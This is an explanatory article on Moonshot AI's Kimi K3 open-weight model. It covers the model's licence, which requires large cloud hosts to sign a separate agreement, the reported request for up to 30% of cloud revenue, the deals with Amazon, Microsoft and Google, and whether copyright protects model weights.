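# Moonshot AI's request for up to 30% of cloud revenue from Kimi K3

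## What is Kimi K3, and who earns money when a cloud company runs it?

Kimi K3 is a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants. The Beijing company Moonshot AI launched it on 16 July 2026 and made it available for anyone to download eleven days later. On 26 August, Reuters reported that Moonshot was seeking up to 30% of the revenue that Microsoft, Google and Amazon would make from K3 services on their clouds (*Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon over Kimi K3*, The Jerusalem Post). The request seems odd at first, because a cloud company that has downloaded a model can run it without the developer's help. Whether it is reasonable depends on what Moonshot gave away in July and who gets the money when someone uses the model.

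### Moonshot AI

Yang Zhilin, an AI researcher who trained at Carnegie Mellon University, founded Moonshot in 2023. Several Chinese technology giants have invested in it. The best known, Alibaba, also competes with Moonshot. Three days after K3's launch, Alibaba previewed a 2.4-trillion-parameter model of its own, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*.

Moonshot kept its first Kimi model closed. According to the blog Interconnected, the response was so poor that the company made every later generation free to download. Almost nobody in the United States had heard of Moonshot until programmers there found that its downloadable models were cheap and good at writing code.

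Moonshot's revenue is small relative to its valuation and it is preparing to go public, so it has an obvious reason to look for income beyond its own apps. *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months* (Stanciuc, 2026) put its annual recurring revenue (current income from subscriptions and usage, projected over a year) at $300 million in June 2026, while a new funding round valued it at more than $30 billion, about a hundred times its revenue. *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO* (Kitson, 2026) reported that the valuation had reached roughly $50 billion by October, with a stock market listing expected in early 2027. Moonshot has filed confidentially for that listing in Hong Kong, according to a report by the Chinese outlet LatePost, relayed by The Information in *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*.

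### The model and its weights

A language model is essentially a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, an algorithm adjusts these numbers until the model can predict text well, and they store most of what it has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, up from 1 trillion in its predecessor (Kimi Team, *Kimi K2*, 2025). The K3 download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026), or a little over half a byte per parameter, because Moonshot stored most of the weights in a four-bit format. Some components, including the attention layers, stay at higher precision, according to SemiAnalysis' technical data page, *Kimi K3*.

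K3 uses only a fraction of its parameters on a given piece of text. It is a "mixture of experts", which means that nearly every layer contains 896 separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and a routing step picks 16 of them each time. Counting the parts that are always in use, about 104 billion parameters are active at once, according to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*. An outside estimate made before the weights came out had put the figure at 50 billion. A host must pay for enough memory to hold all 2.8 trillion parameters, since any expert may be needed next, but it pays for the arithmetic of only 104 billion. That is still more than three times the 32 billion that K2 used.

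Kimi K3 is an *open-weight* model. Moonshot published its trained parameters, or weights, on 27 July, and outsiders can download and run them under Moonshot's licence. The weights of a *closed* model stay on the servers of its developer or the developer's partners, so customers can send it questions but can't download it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the two American models K3 came closest to at launch, are both closed.

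*Open source* means more than open weights. The Stanford computer scientist James Landay complained to Scientific American, in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, that people constantly confuse the two. An open-source model should come with enough code and information for outsiders to study how it works and change it, though researchers and standards bodies still disagree about how much of the training process that includes. A developer can publish a model's weights without releasing its training data or methods.

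People label Moonshot's models inconsistently. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* wrongly uses "open-source" in its title. Databricks, an American data-software company that offers Kimi models to its customers, calls them "proprietary" in its terms of use. Moonshot consistently uses the accurate term, "open-weight", and Willison, who dislikes the licence, gives the company credit for that. An open-weight model's licence can still set conditions on commercial use, as K3's does.

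### Tokens and prices

Developers and cloud companies mostly charge for language models by the token, a unit of text that is typically a short word or a piece of a longer one. They charge one rate for the tokens a model reads and another for the tokens it writes.

At launch, Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, according to its announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026). It charged $0.30 per million for input tokens that the system had recently processed and cached.

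Suppose an employee of a law firm loads a long contract into a review application and asks which clauses are risky. The contract, the question and the application's standing instructions come to 20,000 tokens, and the answer to 2,000. The input costs 6 cents and the output 3 cents, for a total of 9 cents. If the employee then asks another question about the same contract, the application sends the whole text again, but now perhaps 18,000 of the 20,000 input tokens are in the cache. With an answer of the same length, the second request costs a little over 4 cents. Moonshot says that in coding work, more than 90% of the input to its own service comes from the cache.

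These prices are higher than the very low ones buyers had come to expect from Chinese models. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) placed K3's pricing closer to that of Anthropic's mid-tier models than to Moonshot's earlier discounts. This affects who gets paid, because a model that sells for barely more than the cost of the machines leaves almost no profit for the host and developer to divide.

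Running a model on the seller's machines and charging customers by the token is called *Model as a Service*. Moonshot does this directly, and the three big American clouds do it through Bedrock (Amazon), Foundry (Microsoft) and Vertex (Google). If a customer instead rents chips by the hour and installs K3 on them, they pay the cloud for hardware, and there is no token revenue to share. Any company can do this in principle, but analysts cited by Reuters expect few to do so because of the computing cost of such a large model. That leaves the big clouds as the main route to corporate customers.

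### One request, five businesses

The law firm's question passes through up to five businesses on its way to an answer.

The *application company* wrote the contract-review software. It charges the law firm, usually by subscription, and buys tokens to answer the firm's questions. It sends the 20,000 tokens to a *cloud platform*, which checks the account, meters the usage and issues the bill. The *host* has the weights loaded across a large group of chips and generates the answer. The *chip owner* may be the host or a company that rents the chips out. The *developer*, Moonshot, trained the model, perhaps months earlier.

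One company often fills several of these roles. When Amazon serves a model through Bedrock from its own data centres, it is the platform, the host and the chip owner. On other services, the roles are split between companies. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to competing hosts, listed seven providers of K3 on the day the weights were released.

Once a host has its copy of the model, it can answer the law firm's question without using Moonshot's computers, and Moonshot has no way of seeing that anyone asked it. The developer therefore receives money only if a contract or licence requires it. The table shows where the 9 cents goes under three arrangements.

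| | Developer runs its own model | Cloud runs a closed model under contract | Cloud runs downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application company | Pays the developer 9 cents | Pays the cloud 9 cents | Pays the cloud 9 cents |
| Platform and host | The developer fills both roles | The cloud keeps what the contract leaves it | The cloud keeps all 9 cents |
| Chip owner | Earns rent from the developer, unless the developer owns the chips | Earns rent from the cloud, unless the cloud owns the chips | Earns rent from the cloud, unless the cloud owns the chips |
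| Developer | Keeps what remains after the serving cost | Receives the share in the contract | Receives nothing, unless a licence or contract says otherwise |

For its first eleven days, K3 was on sale only in the first of these ways. Customers used Moonshot's apps or its API (the connection through which one company's software sends requests to another's), under a contract with Beijing Moonshot Technology Co., Ltd. and its affiliates (*Kimi Terms of Services*, 2026). This arrangement is best for a developer that has enough chips, but Moonshot did not. Three days after the launch, it stopped taking new subscriptions because demand exceeded its computing capacity. American export controls have restricted Chinese laboratories' access to advanced AI chips since 2022, so Moonshot could not simply buy more. Extra capacity would also not win over customers who refuse to send sensitive data to a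 Chinese company's systems.

A contract with a cloud company solves both problems. The developer of a closed model also has a strong bargaining position, because the cloud company cannot offer the model until the developer agrees to supply it, and the developer can set a price for agreeing. The application company gets one bill, from the cloud company, and doesn't see how the other two split the money.

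The developer loses that leverage when others can download the weights. Before K3, according to Interconnected, providers hosted Chinese open models by downloading the weights, getting them running and selling tokens, without any deal with the developer. The developer earned money from its own service, while other companies collected revenue that it might otherwise have earned. K2's licence required the largest commercial users to display the model's name, but not to pay.

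Moonshot still benefited from this arrangement. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American that publishing the weights lets the model run on computing capacity that other companies have already paid for. Their data centres distribute the model, and some people who first use Kimi there may later subscribe to Moonshot's own products. This was probably a good trade when Moonshot was little known, but it is a worse one now that its model is in heavy demand and customers go to other hosts because Moonshot is short of chips.

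Moonshot is trying to change the terms with the K3 licence. Any Model as a Service business whose corporate group takes in more than $20 million over twelve months must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all far exceed that threshold. On the first day, most of the seven hosts on OpenRouter charged the same $3 and $15 as Moonshot, but list prices don't show how much of the money, if any, went to Moonshot.

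## What did Moonshot ask for, and did the three clouds agree?

Moonshot asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from K3. By early November, Amazon was selling K3 on Bedrock and Microsoft was selling a newer version, K3.1 Pro, on Foundry. Chinese news outlets reported that both companies were sharing revenue with Moonshot, but none gave a percentage. Google had published instructions for customers to run K3 themselves, but nobody has reported that it signed a deal with Moonshot.

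### The request

Moonshot was seeking up to 30% of the revenue from K3-related services on Azure, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google Cloud, according to a Reuters report that The Jerusalem Post carried on 26 August 2026. Reuters cited three people familiar with the talks, who would not give their names because the discussions were private. The talks were at an early stage and might come to nothing. Microsoft, Google and AWS declined to comment and Moonshot did not respond, so no company had confirmed that it was negotiating.

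Moonshot asked for up to 30% of the revenue, so a contract could set the rate at 10%, or at a rate that changes with the volume of use. On the law firm's 9-cent question, Moonshot would receive 2.7 cents at 30% and 0.9 cents at 10%. The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants 30% of what US clouds earn from Kimi K3* includes "up to" in its text but omits it from the headline.

It is also unclear what "K3-related services" covers. It must mainly mean token sales, since the two sides were discussing how to audit token use. It might also include the chips customers rent to run K3, which would matter a good deal for Google.

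The 30% figure seems to be the top of Moonshot's general price list rather than a number invented for the three clouds. A report on 7 August had already given 30% as the ceiling for large users of K3, and Reuters noted that the request was in line with the terms Moonshot had outlined for such customers. Sellers often accept less than their list price from very large buyers.

The sources told Reuters that Moonshot already had similar agreements with some smaller cloud platforms, but they gave no names or terms. Chinasoft International, a Chinese IT services company listed in Hong Kong, said publicly in July that it had a revenue-sharing agreement with Moonshot, but did not disclose the split.

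These agreements show that Moonshot could get other businesses to share revenue, but they are weak evidence of what Microsoft or Amazon would pay. A small platform may need K3 to attract customers, while the big clouds have many other models to sell and can offer Moonshot far more customers.

The three clouds also had to consider that other companies, such as Alibaba, could ask for whatever terms they gave Moonshot. Reuters described a possible agreement as the first big revenue-sharing pact between a Chinese AI company and a major American cloud. Its sources said Alibaba was already seeking similar agreements with major users of its own new open model.

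### What the two sides had not settled

One of the three sources said the companies had not yet settled how to split the revenue, what data Moonshot could have, or how to audit token use, so none of the clouds had accepted Moonshot's figure of 30%.

Auditing is a problem because only the cloud company has the usage records. The Next Web pointed out that the company counting the usage would also be the one paying the share. Moonshot would have to trust the cloud's figures or obtain a right to check them.

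The Next Web thought data access was the issue most likely to decide the talks. Before they send anything sensitive, corporate customers will want to know how much of their prompts and answers a Chinese company can see. The law firm's prompt, for example, contains a client's contract.

Reuters did not report how much access Moonshot wanted. It may have asked only for usage records, which would show that a customer sent 20,000 tokens but not what the tokens contained. Or it may have wanted the prompts and answers, which a developer can study to find a model's weaknesses and use to train the next one. A cloud company could share usage records fairly easily, but sharing prompts and answers would put its corporate business at risk.

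In a post about another developer's open-weight models, AWS had already promised that Bedrock runs models entirely on infrastructure Amazon operates, and that Amazon does not share customers' content with the companies that supply the models. If Amazon kept this promise for K3, Moonshot could receive at most usage figures.

Politics made agreement even harder. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said in July that he might put Moonshot on a trade blacklist. The Next Web warned that deals reported at this early stage of talks are the most likely to fall through quietly, but K3 was available on Amazon Bedrock less than four weeks later.

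### Amazon

Amazon and Moonshot were already partners before K3 launched. On 10 July, six days before the launch, IT168's *月之暗面Kimi借助亚马逊云科技推进全球业务发展* (2026) reported that Moonshot was using Amazon's data centres to extend its service around the world. Moonshot had also put Kimi on AWS Marketplace, where companies buy software through their Amazon accounts, and the two planned joint products for finance, healthcare and manufacturing. Bedrock already carried an earlier model, Kimi K2.5, and more of the latest Kimi models were to follow.

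The IT168 article reads like a press release, but its date is useful. K3 would probably have reached Bedrock eventually even if Moonshot had never asked for 30%, so its arrival there is weaker evidence of a new deal than it seems.

For the first weeks after Moonshot published the weights, Amazon's customers could install Kimi K3 themselves on rented Amazon machines, a more laborious option in which Amazon sells no tokens. HKU SPACE's *Deploying Kimi K3 on AWS*, which was online by late August, explains how to do this with SageMaker HyperPod and Elastic Kubernetes Service, two of Amazon's tools for managing large groups of computers.

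The Bedrock listing changed that. On 21 September, TMTPost's *亚马逊官宣接入Kimi K3，Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* reported that Amazon had announced K3 on Bedrock, where corporate developers could now call it directly. Lü (2026) reported the same news in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, in *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地*. According to both headlines, revenue sharing between Kimi and overseas clouds had formally taken effect. Under the arrangement the articles described, a cloud company offers Kimi on its platform and shares the revenue with Moonshot based on customer usage.

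TMTPost published its report at 14:25 and Yicai at 14:36. The two share whole phrases, so both probably worked from the same text and don't independently confirm each other. Neither outlet named its source or quoted Amazon on payments. Moonshot stood to gain from the news because it was preparing to sell shares, and a contract with Amazon would impress investors. Amazon had less reason to publicize that it was paying a company the Treasury Secretary had threatened to blacklist.

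TMTPost also overstated what had happened when it called this the first time a Chinese model company had supplied the world's three major clouds on a revenue-sharing basis. It named only Amazon of the three, and it described Moonshot as still pursuing such arrangements with several overseas clouds.

Even so, the central claim is probably true. In August, the sources had described this kind of deal as the aim of the talks. Amazon is large enough to need a separate agreement under the K3 licence, so it very likely signed something. But that agreement could set a share well below 30%, or replace the percentage with another kind of payment. The Chinese reports leave some room for this, because they described a split based on usage, while Reuters' sources had described a share of revenue.

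Both outlets also reported that K3 was on Bailian, Alibaba Cloud's model service, under a similar arrangement. Alibaba is one of Moonshot's investors, so that deal is a weak guide to the American ones.

### Microsoft

K3 reached Microsoft's customers through Fireworks AI almost a month before Reuters reported any talks. Fireworks runs open models on its own infrastructure and sells access to them. By 30 July, three days after Moonshot published the weights, it was offering K3 inside Microsoft Foundry. According to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026), Microsoft handles purchasing, user identity, billing and governance, and Fireworks supplies the computing capacity and the software that generates the answers.

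Microsoft's catalogue entry for the service, *FW-Kimi-K3*, labels it a "Non-Microsoft Product" and names Moonshot as the author of the model and Fireworks as the publisher. It warns customers that their data will leave Microsoft's systems and that Foundry's documentation on where data stays does not apply. A law firm that had promised its clients to keep their documents within Microsoft's systems could not use K3 through this service.

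This helps explain why Moonshot would negotiate with Microsoft when K3 was already on Foundry. If Microsoft ran the model itself, Moonshot could reach customers who would not accept a third company handling their data. It is also unclear whether anyone paid Moonshot for K3 under the Fireworks arrangement. Fireworks may be one of the smaller platforms that had signed an agreement, but Reuters' sources did not name those platforms.

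Moonshot unveiled its next model, K3.1 Pro, on 23 October and planned to release its weights on 4 November, according to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, which makes it better at coding and other multi-step work. A company that already knew how to run K3 would probably have had little trouble running K3.1 Pro.

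On 5 November, Microsoft (2026) announced the model in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro comes to Microsoft Foundry*. The post lists Moonshot among the developers whose open-weight models Foundry features, alongside Nvidia, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, and says separately that customers can get more models through partners such as Fireworks. It does not mention Fireworks as the host of K3.1 Pro, so Microsoft seems to be offering the model itself. Microsoft set the price at $2.30 per million input tokens, $0.23 per million cached input tokens and $11.50 per million output tokens. It did not mention any payment to Moonshot.

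Within days, Foundry's customers could also buy the same model through Fireworks. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (Microsoft, 2026) lists this version at $2.05 for input and $10.35 for output, about a tenth less than Microsoft's own. The law firm's question would cost 6.9 cents from Microsoft and 6.2 cents from Fireworks.

We can't infer Moonshot's share from that price gap, because Fireworks may also be paying Moonshot, and the two hosts may have different costs or want different profits.

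The claim that Microsoft pays comes from Guandian's *月之暗面Kimi K3.1 Pro登陆微软Foundry 上下文窗口达100万token* (2026), a three-sentence news item of 6 November. Guandian called K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model on Microsoft's cloud to use revenue sharing, and said Microsoft was the second of the leading global clouds to partner with Moonshot, after AWS. It introduced both claims with "it is understood", a stock phrase in Chinese journalism, and named no source. In a note under the item, Guandian says it compiled the item from public information and advises readers to verify it before relying on it.

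The evidence for a Microsoft payment is therefore weaker than for an Amazon one, though the timing supports it a little. Microsoft had K3.1 Pro on sale one day after the planned release of the weights and several days before Fireworks, which had been very quick to offer K3. Moonshot and Microsoft had probably prepared the launch together, but companies can do that without sharing revenue, and Google had worked with Moonshot on K3 in July.

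### Google

Google Cloud announced support for K3 as soon as the weights were released, and thanked Moonshot for its "close collaboration". It offered customers three ways to run the model. The easiest was a one-click template in Model Garden, the catalogue within Vertex (now called the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform). Google also published tested set-ups for its AI hardware, and pointed customers with very large workloads to a system that spreads them across many machines.

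All of these are ways for customers to deploy K3 on Google's machines, rather than Model as a Service. Both hardware configurations Google described use 16 of Nvidia's high-end chips, spread over two or four machines. Google also told customers to read the K3 licence and make sure their use complied with it.

Under this arrangement, Google has no token revenue to share. Moonshot could earn money from it only if "K3-related services" included the rent on the chips, and Google seems unlikely to agree to that. Customers can run any model on those chips, so Google would be sharing revenue from its ordinary hardware business.

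On 21 July, Google Cloud gave notice that in three months it would retire 16 of the open models it sold by the token, including Kimi K2 Thinking. It suggested that customers deploy the same models themselves or move to another service that Google still ran. The notice covers only models being retired, so it doesn't show whether Google later added K3. But Google was probably not eager to pay for the right to offer K3 while it was shutting down another Kimi service.

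The only hint about the outcome of Google's talks is Guandian's report that Microsoft became Moonshot's second big cloud partner in November, after AWS. If that is right, Google had not signed by then, though it may still have been negotiating.

### Where each claim stands

The fact that a cloud offers K3 does not prove that it pays Moonshot 30%, or anything at all. Moonshot's planned stock market listing may bring more information, since companies that go public normally have to explain where their revenue comes from.

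| Claim | Source | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot sought up to 30% of revenue from K3-related services on the three clouds | Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post | Reported from three unnamed sources |
| Some smaller cloud platforms signed similar agreements | Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post | Reported from unnamed sources |
| Chinasoft International has a revenue-sharing agreement with Moonshot | Chinasoft, cited in The Jerusalem Post | Confirmed by Chinasoft, without the split |
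| K3 is on Foundry through Fireworks | Microsoft | Confirmed by Microsoft |
| K3 is on Bedrock | TMTPost and Yicai | Confirmed by Amazon, according to TMTPost |
| Amazon shares K3 revenue with Moonshot | TMTPost and Yicai | Reported from unnamed sources |
| K3.1 Pro is on Foundry, from Microsoft and through Fireworks | Microsoft and Microsoft | Confirmed by Microsoft |
| Microsoft shares K3.1 Pro revenue with Moonshot | Guandian | Reported from unnamed sources |
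| Google's customers can deploy K3 themselves | Google Cloud | Confirmed by Google |
| Google has agreed to share revenue | None | Unknown |
| The percentage that Amazon or Microsoft pays | None | Unknown |

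## How can a developer publish its weights and still charge for hosting?

A developer can attach a licence to the weights that requires anyone who downloads them to have permission for commercial use. Moonshot gives almost everyone this permission for free, but before using K3 commercially, large companies that sell access to language models must sign a separate agreement that sets the price. Whether a court would enforce this requirement is a separate question.

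### From K2 to K3

Moonshot released K2 in July 2025 under a lightly edited version of the MIT licence. The standard MIT licence lets anyone use, copy, change and sell the software, as long as they keep the licence notice with it and accept that it comes without a warranty. Moonshot's version, available in full in ScanCode LicenseDB's *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*, adds one condition. A company that used K2 in a commercial product with more than 100 million monthly active users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, had to display "Kimi K2" prominently in the product's interface.

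Having to display the Kimi name made almost no difference to cloud companies, since a host that sells Kimi by name already does so. It mattered more to application companies, some of which would rather not tell customers whose model they use.

K3 has its own licence, the Kimi K3 License, and Willison noticed that it no longer calls itself a modified MIT licence. Much of the MIT wording is still there. The text that Moonshot AI published with the weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, opens with the same broad permission. It also explicitly allows people to run, deploy and fine-tune the model (fine-tuning means training it further on new data). Five numbered sections follow:

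1. Users must keep the copyright notice and obey applicable laws. K2's licence did not mention obeying the law.
2. Large Model as a Service businesses need a separate agreement with Moonshot. This is the hosting clause, and it is the basis for Moonshot's request for a share of revenue.
3. Very large products must display "Kimi K3". The thresholds are the same as K2's.
4. Internal use is exempt from the hosting and display clauses, and so is use through Moonshot's own products or its "certified inference partners".
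5. Moonshot gives no warranty for the software or its output. K2's disclaimer mentioned only the software.

A big cloud company has its own reason to want a contract with Moonshot. Under the public licence's warranty section, the host has no claim against Moonshot if a customer sues over something K3 wrote. A host that pays for the model could ask for some protection.

### The hosting clause

If a company or one of its affiliates operates a Model as a Service business, and the group's total revenue exceeds $20 million over any consecutive 12 months, the company must sign a separate agreement before using K3, or anything derived from it, for "any commercial purpose".

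The revenue test counts everything the company and its affiliates earn, from any product, though some press accounts leave this unclear. A company that makes $19 million a year from data storage and $2 million from hosting other developers' models would need an agreement before selling its first K3 token. A large company can't avoid the clause by hosting K3 through a small subsidiary, because the parent's revenue counts too.

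The hosting clause applies to a whole corporate group that brings in $20 million a year, while the display clause applies to a product that brings in $20 million a month, or $240 million a year. Interconnected called the hosting threshold "comically low" and noted that almost every cloud platform that resells models is already above it.

The clause mainly restricts reselling K3 as a cloud service, as Interconnected described it, but it also covers other uses. A company that meets the first condition by selling access to any language model needs an agreement for every commercial use of K3, including uses unrelated to hosting. For example, GitHub would need Moonshot's agreement to run K3 inside a coding tool, because its parent, Microsoft, sells models through Foundry.

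Moonshot defines Model as a Service as giving outsiders access to a language model, or to fine-tuning, in a way that gives them "meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data". An ordinary API fits this definition. The definition excludes products for end users in which the model is "solely embedded within specific features or harnesses", as well as the "mere relaying of requests to models hosted by others". A harness is the software around a model that gives it instructions and tools, as in a coding agent.

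As early reports said, products with K3 embedded in them are excluded, but only in the sense that selling one does not make a company a Model as a Service business. The exclusion doesn't help a company that already is one, such as Microsoft.

The exemption for internal use covers the big clouds too. A use counts as internal if nobody outside the company gets access to the model, its outputs or its capabilities. Microsoft's engineers, for example, could use K3 to analyse the company's own records without an agreement.

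The licence contains no percentage. It does not mention revenue sharing at all, so Moonshot could instead ask for a flat fee, or for no money. The 30% that Reuters reported is therefore Moonshot's opening position in a negotiation, and a cloud company can bargain over it without disputing the licence. Moonshot has some leverage too, since nothing in the text obliges it to offer an agreement on reasonable terms, or to offer one at all. (Alibaba has set similar terms for a model of its own.)

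K3 is open-weight in the usual sense, though one Hugging Face user complained that it isn't and called it "a licensable model essentially". That description is about right for a company like Amazon.

### Five cases

The table applies the clause to five companies. The first two are invented, and the bank stands for any large bank that does not sell access to models.

| Company | Runs a Model as a Service business? | Group revenue over $20 million? | Needs an agreement? |
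|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting start-up with $5 million in revenue | Yes | No | No |
| Inference company with $100 million in revenue | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes, except for internal use |
| Bank running K3 for its own staff | No | Yes | No |
| Harvey, with a legal model trained from K3 | Probably not | Yes | Probably not |

The start-up can sell K3 tokens and keep all the money. It has plenty of room to grow, since $20 million would pay for about 220 million of the law firm's 9-cent questions at Moonshot's launch prices. But if a large company buys the start-up, the buyer's revenue will count towards the threshold. The 12-month period can also start at any time, so the start-up could cross the threshold in the middle of a financial year. The licence has no grace period for a host that is already serving K3 when it crosses. Read literally, the licence would require the host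 to stop until it had signed an agreement.

The inference company, whose business is running other developers' models, needs an agreement even if K3 brings in only 1% of its revenue. Its customers don't need one, because the licence applies to people who obtain a copy of the model, and customers only send prompts to the host. They are bound by the host's own terms instead, which can be stricter than Moonshot's. Databricks, for example, can suspend customers whom it reasonably suspects of breaking its terms for Kimi models.

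Amazon needs an agreement with Moonshot to sell K3 on Bedrock. It would also need one to put K3 in a shopping assistant, even though the assistant would be an end-user product. A retailer of the same size that didn't sell access to models could build the same assistant without an agreement, and would only have to display the name "Kimi K3" if the product was large enough.

The bank is outside the hosting clause because it does not run a Model as a Service business and because its staff are using the model internally. The internal-use exemption ends when outputs reach third parties, so it arguably would not cover a letter that K3 drafted and an employee sent to a customer. The bank still would not need an agreement, because it would not be selling access to a model. But it might have to display "Kimi K3" if it used the model in a service that earned more than $20 million a month, and it is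 unclear where the name would go on a letter.

Harvey sells AI software to law firms and has a legal model trained from K3. The licence's hosting clause covers derivative works, so the extra training does not exempt Harvey's model. But the clause probably doesn't apply to Harvey, because lawyers use the model inside its software, which makes it an end-user product. The display clause also covers derivatives, so Harvey would have to show the name "Kimi K3" if the product earned more than $20 million a month.

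If Harvey let law firms call the legal model directly from their own systems, it would be running a Model as a Service business and would need an agreement for its existing software as well as the new service.

If Harvey pays an outside host to run its model, the host is making commercial use of a derivative of K3 and may need its own agreement. Even a certified partner might need one, because the hosting and display clauses mention both the software and its derivative works, but the exemption for certified partners mentions only the software. This may just be loose drafting, but a company that plans to build a business on a fine-tuned K3 should probably ask Moonshot to clarify it.

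### When a partner hosts K3 on a larger cloud

The licence is hardest to apply when one company runs the model and another sells it, as Fireworks and Microsoft do with K3 on Foundry. Fireworks is clearly a Model as a Service business, so it needs an agreement if its revenue is over the threshold. Its revenue very likely exceeds that amount, because it serves Microsoft's customers.

It is less clear whether Microsoft needs one too. Relaying requests to a model that someone else hosts does not count as Model as a Service, which protects companies that do nothing else, possibly including OpenRouter. But Microsoft sells other models from its own machines, so it runs a Model as a Service business regardless of what it does with K3. Whether it needs one therefore depends on whether passing requests to Fireworks counts as "using" K3 for a commercial purpose, and the licence does not define "using".

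Microsoft could argue that the licence doesn't apply to it, because the licence covers people who obtain a copy of the weights and Microsoft has none in this arrangement. Moonshot could reply that Microsoft is selling access to K3 and does more than relay requests. The later K3.1 Pro service through Fireworks shows that this distinction is hard to draw. Microsoft's announcement says developers can choose a direct passthrough to Fireworks or an interface in which Foundry manages the session itself. Managing a session means keeping track of a conversation from one request to the next, which is arguably more than "mere relaying".

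The exemption for certified partners may make this argument unnecessary. If Moonshot has certified Fireworks, anyone who uses K3 through Fireworks is exempt, apparently including Microsoft. The licence does not list the certified partners or explain how a company becomes one, although signing an agreement with Moonshot is presumably part of it. On the most natural reading, Fireworks needs an agreement for this service and Microsoft doesn't. If Microsoft ran K3 on its own machines, it would clearly need one.

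This reading seems to open a loophole, but only for a modest amount of traffic. A big cloud could relay its customers' requests to an unrelated host with less than $20 million in revenue, and neither company would have to pay Moonshot. The money the host earned from those requests would count towards its own $20 million, so too much traffic would push it over the limit.

Google may need an agreement with Moonshot even though it sells no K3 tokens. Its customers run K3 themselves on rented machines, so each has to check its own use against the licence. But Google also sells access to other models, and it offers a ready-made K3 template to rent out more hardware, which could count as a commercial use of K3. Moonshot worked with Google on the launch, so it probably doesn't object.

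Two other terms are vague enough to cause disputes. The licence does not define "affiliates". In commercial contracts the word usually means companies under common control, so a start-up would not normally have to count the revenue of an investor with a small stake. It is also unclear when a model is "solely embedded" in a product. A tool that summarises contracts would qualify, but a chat window that only passes the user's text to K3 is closer to API access.

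### Did K3.1 Pro change the terms?

K3.1 Pro's licence has a different name, "kimi-k3.1-pro", according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* on Hugging Face. The new name is weak evidence that the terms changed, because Moonshot would have had to edit the text anyway to make products display the new model's name instead of "Kimi K3".

Guandian's report that Microsoft shares revenue from K3.1 Pro suggests that large hosts still need an agreement. But Microsoft might have agreed to pay for other reasons, such as early access to the weights or technical help, so it is unclear whether Moonshot kept the $20 million threshold and the exemptions.

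A company that dislikes the newer terms can stay with an older model. The K2 and K3 licences have no expiry date, so a small host can keep serving K3 without an agreement. Even Amazon could host K2 without paying Moonshot, though its customers would get a much weaker model.

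## Could a cloud company host K3 without Moonshot's agreement?

A cloud company could download K3 and start selling it the same day. Moonshot has no technical way to prevent this, so it would have to sue or refuse to work with the company in future. It could sue for copyright infringement, but no US court has decided whether copyright protects a model's weights, and two scholars who studied the question in detail think it probably doesn't. It could also sue for breach of contract, but that claim has problems too. A large cloud company still has good commercial reasons to sign an agreement with Moonshot.

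### Does copyright protect the weights?

Public software licences depend mainly on copyright. Copying someone else's program is normally unlawful, and a licence permits it on certain conditions. American courts enforce those conditions. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, a 2008 case about model railway software, in which a federal appeals court treated the terms of the software's open-source licence as copyright conditions.

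Moonshot AI drafted the K3 licence in the same way. It grants permission "subject to the following conditions", one of which is the separate agreement for large hosts. The wording matters because breaking a mere promise in a licence breaches the contract but does not infringe copyright. To support an infringement claim, the condition must also relate to something that copyright controls, such as copying. A host has to copy K3's weights onto many chips, so the condition would probably meet that test.

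All this assumes that the weights are protected by copyright. Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that weights usually aren't.

Henderson and Lemley start from the rule that US copyright requires a human author. The US Copyright Office compares someone who prompts an image generator to a client who instructs a commissioned artist, because the prompter describes the picture but the machine determines how it is drawn. Similarly, Moonshot's engineers chose the data and the model's design, but an algorithm set each of the 2.8 trillion weights. Henderson and Lemley add that copyright does not cover a process or method of operation, and weights are arguably just a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

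Recent case law supports the authorship argument only indirectly. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, Stephen Thaler lost his bid to register an image with his AI system as its only author. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal on 2 March 2026, but according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026), it could still take up the question in a later case. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes in its article *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that the decision leaves open how much human involvement is enough. Moonshot would have a better case than Thaler did because it would name its engineers as the authors.

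Moonshot's best argument is probably a comparison with object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Copyright protects object code even though people can't easily read it, and a host would copy K3 in full. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, while nobody wrote the weights. Heather Meeker, a lawyer who specialises in open-source licensing, similarly says in Stanford Law School's *Why Open Source AI Is Having Its Moment* that models are "not binary translations of source code at all". This seems right, but a judge might still be reluctant to let a huge company copy a rival's expensive work without paying.

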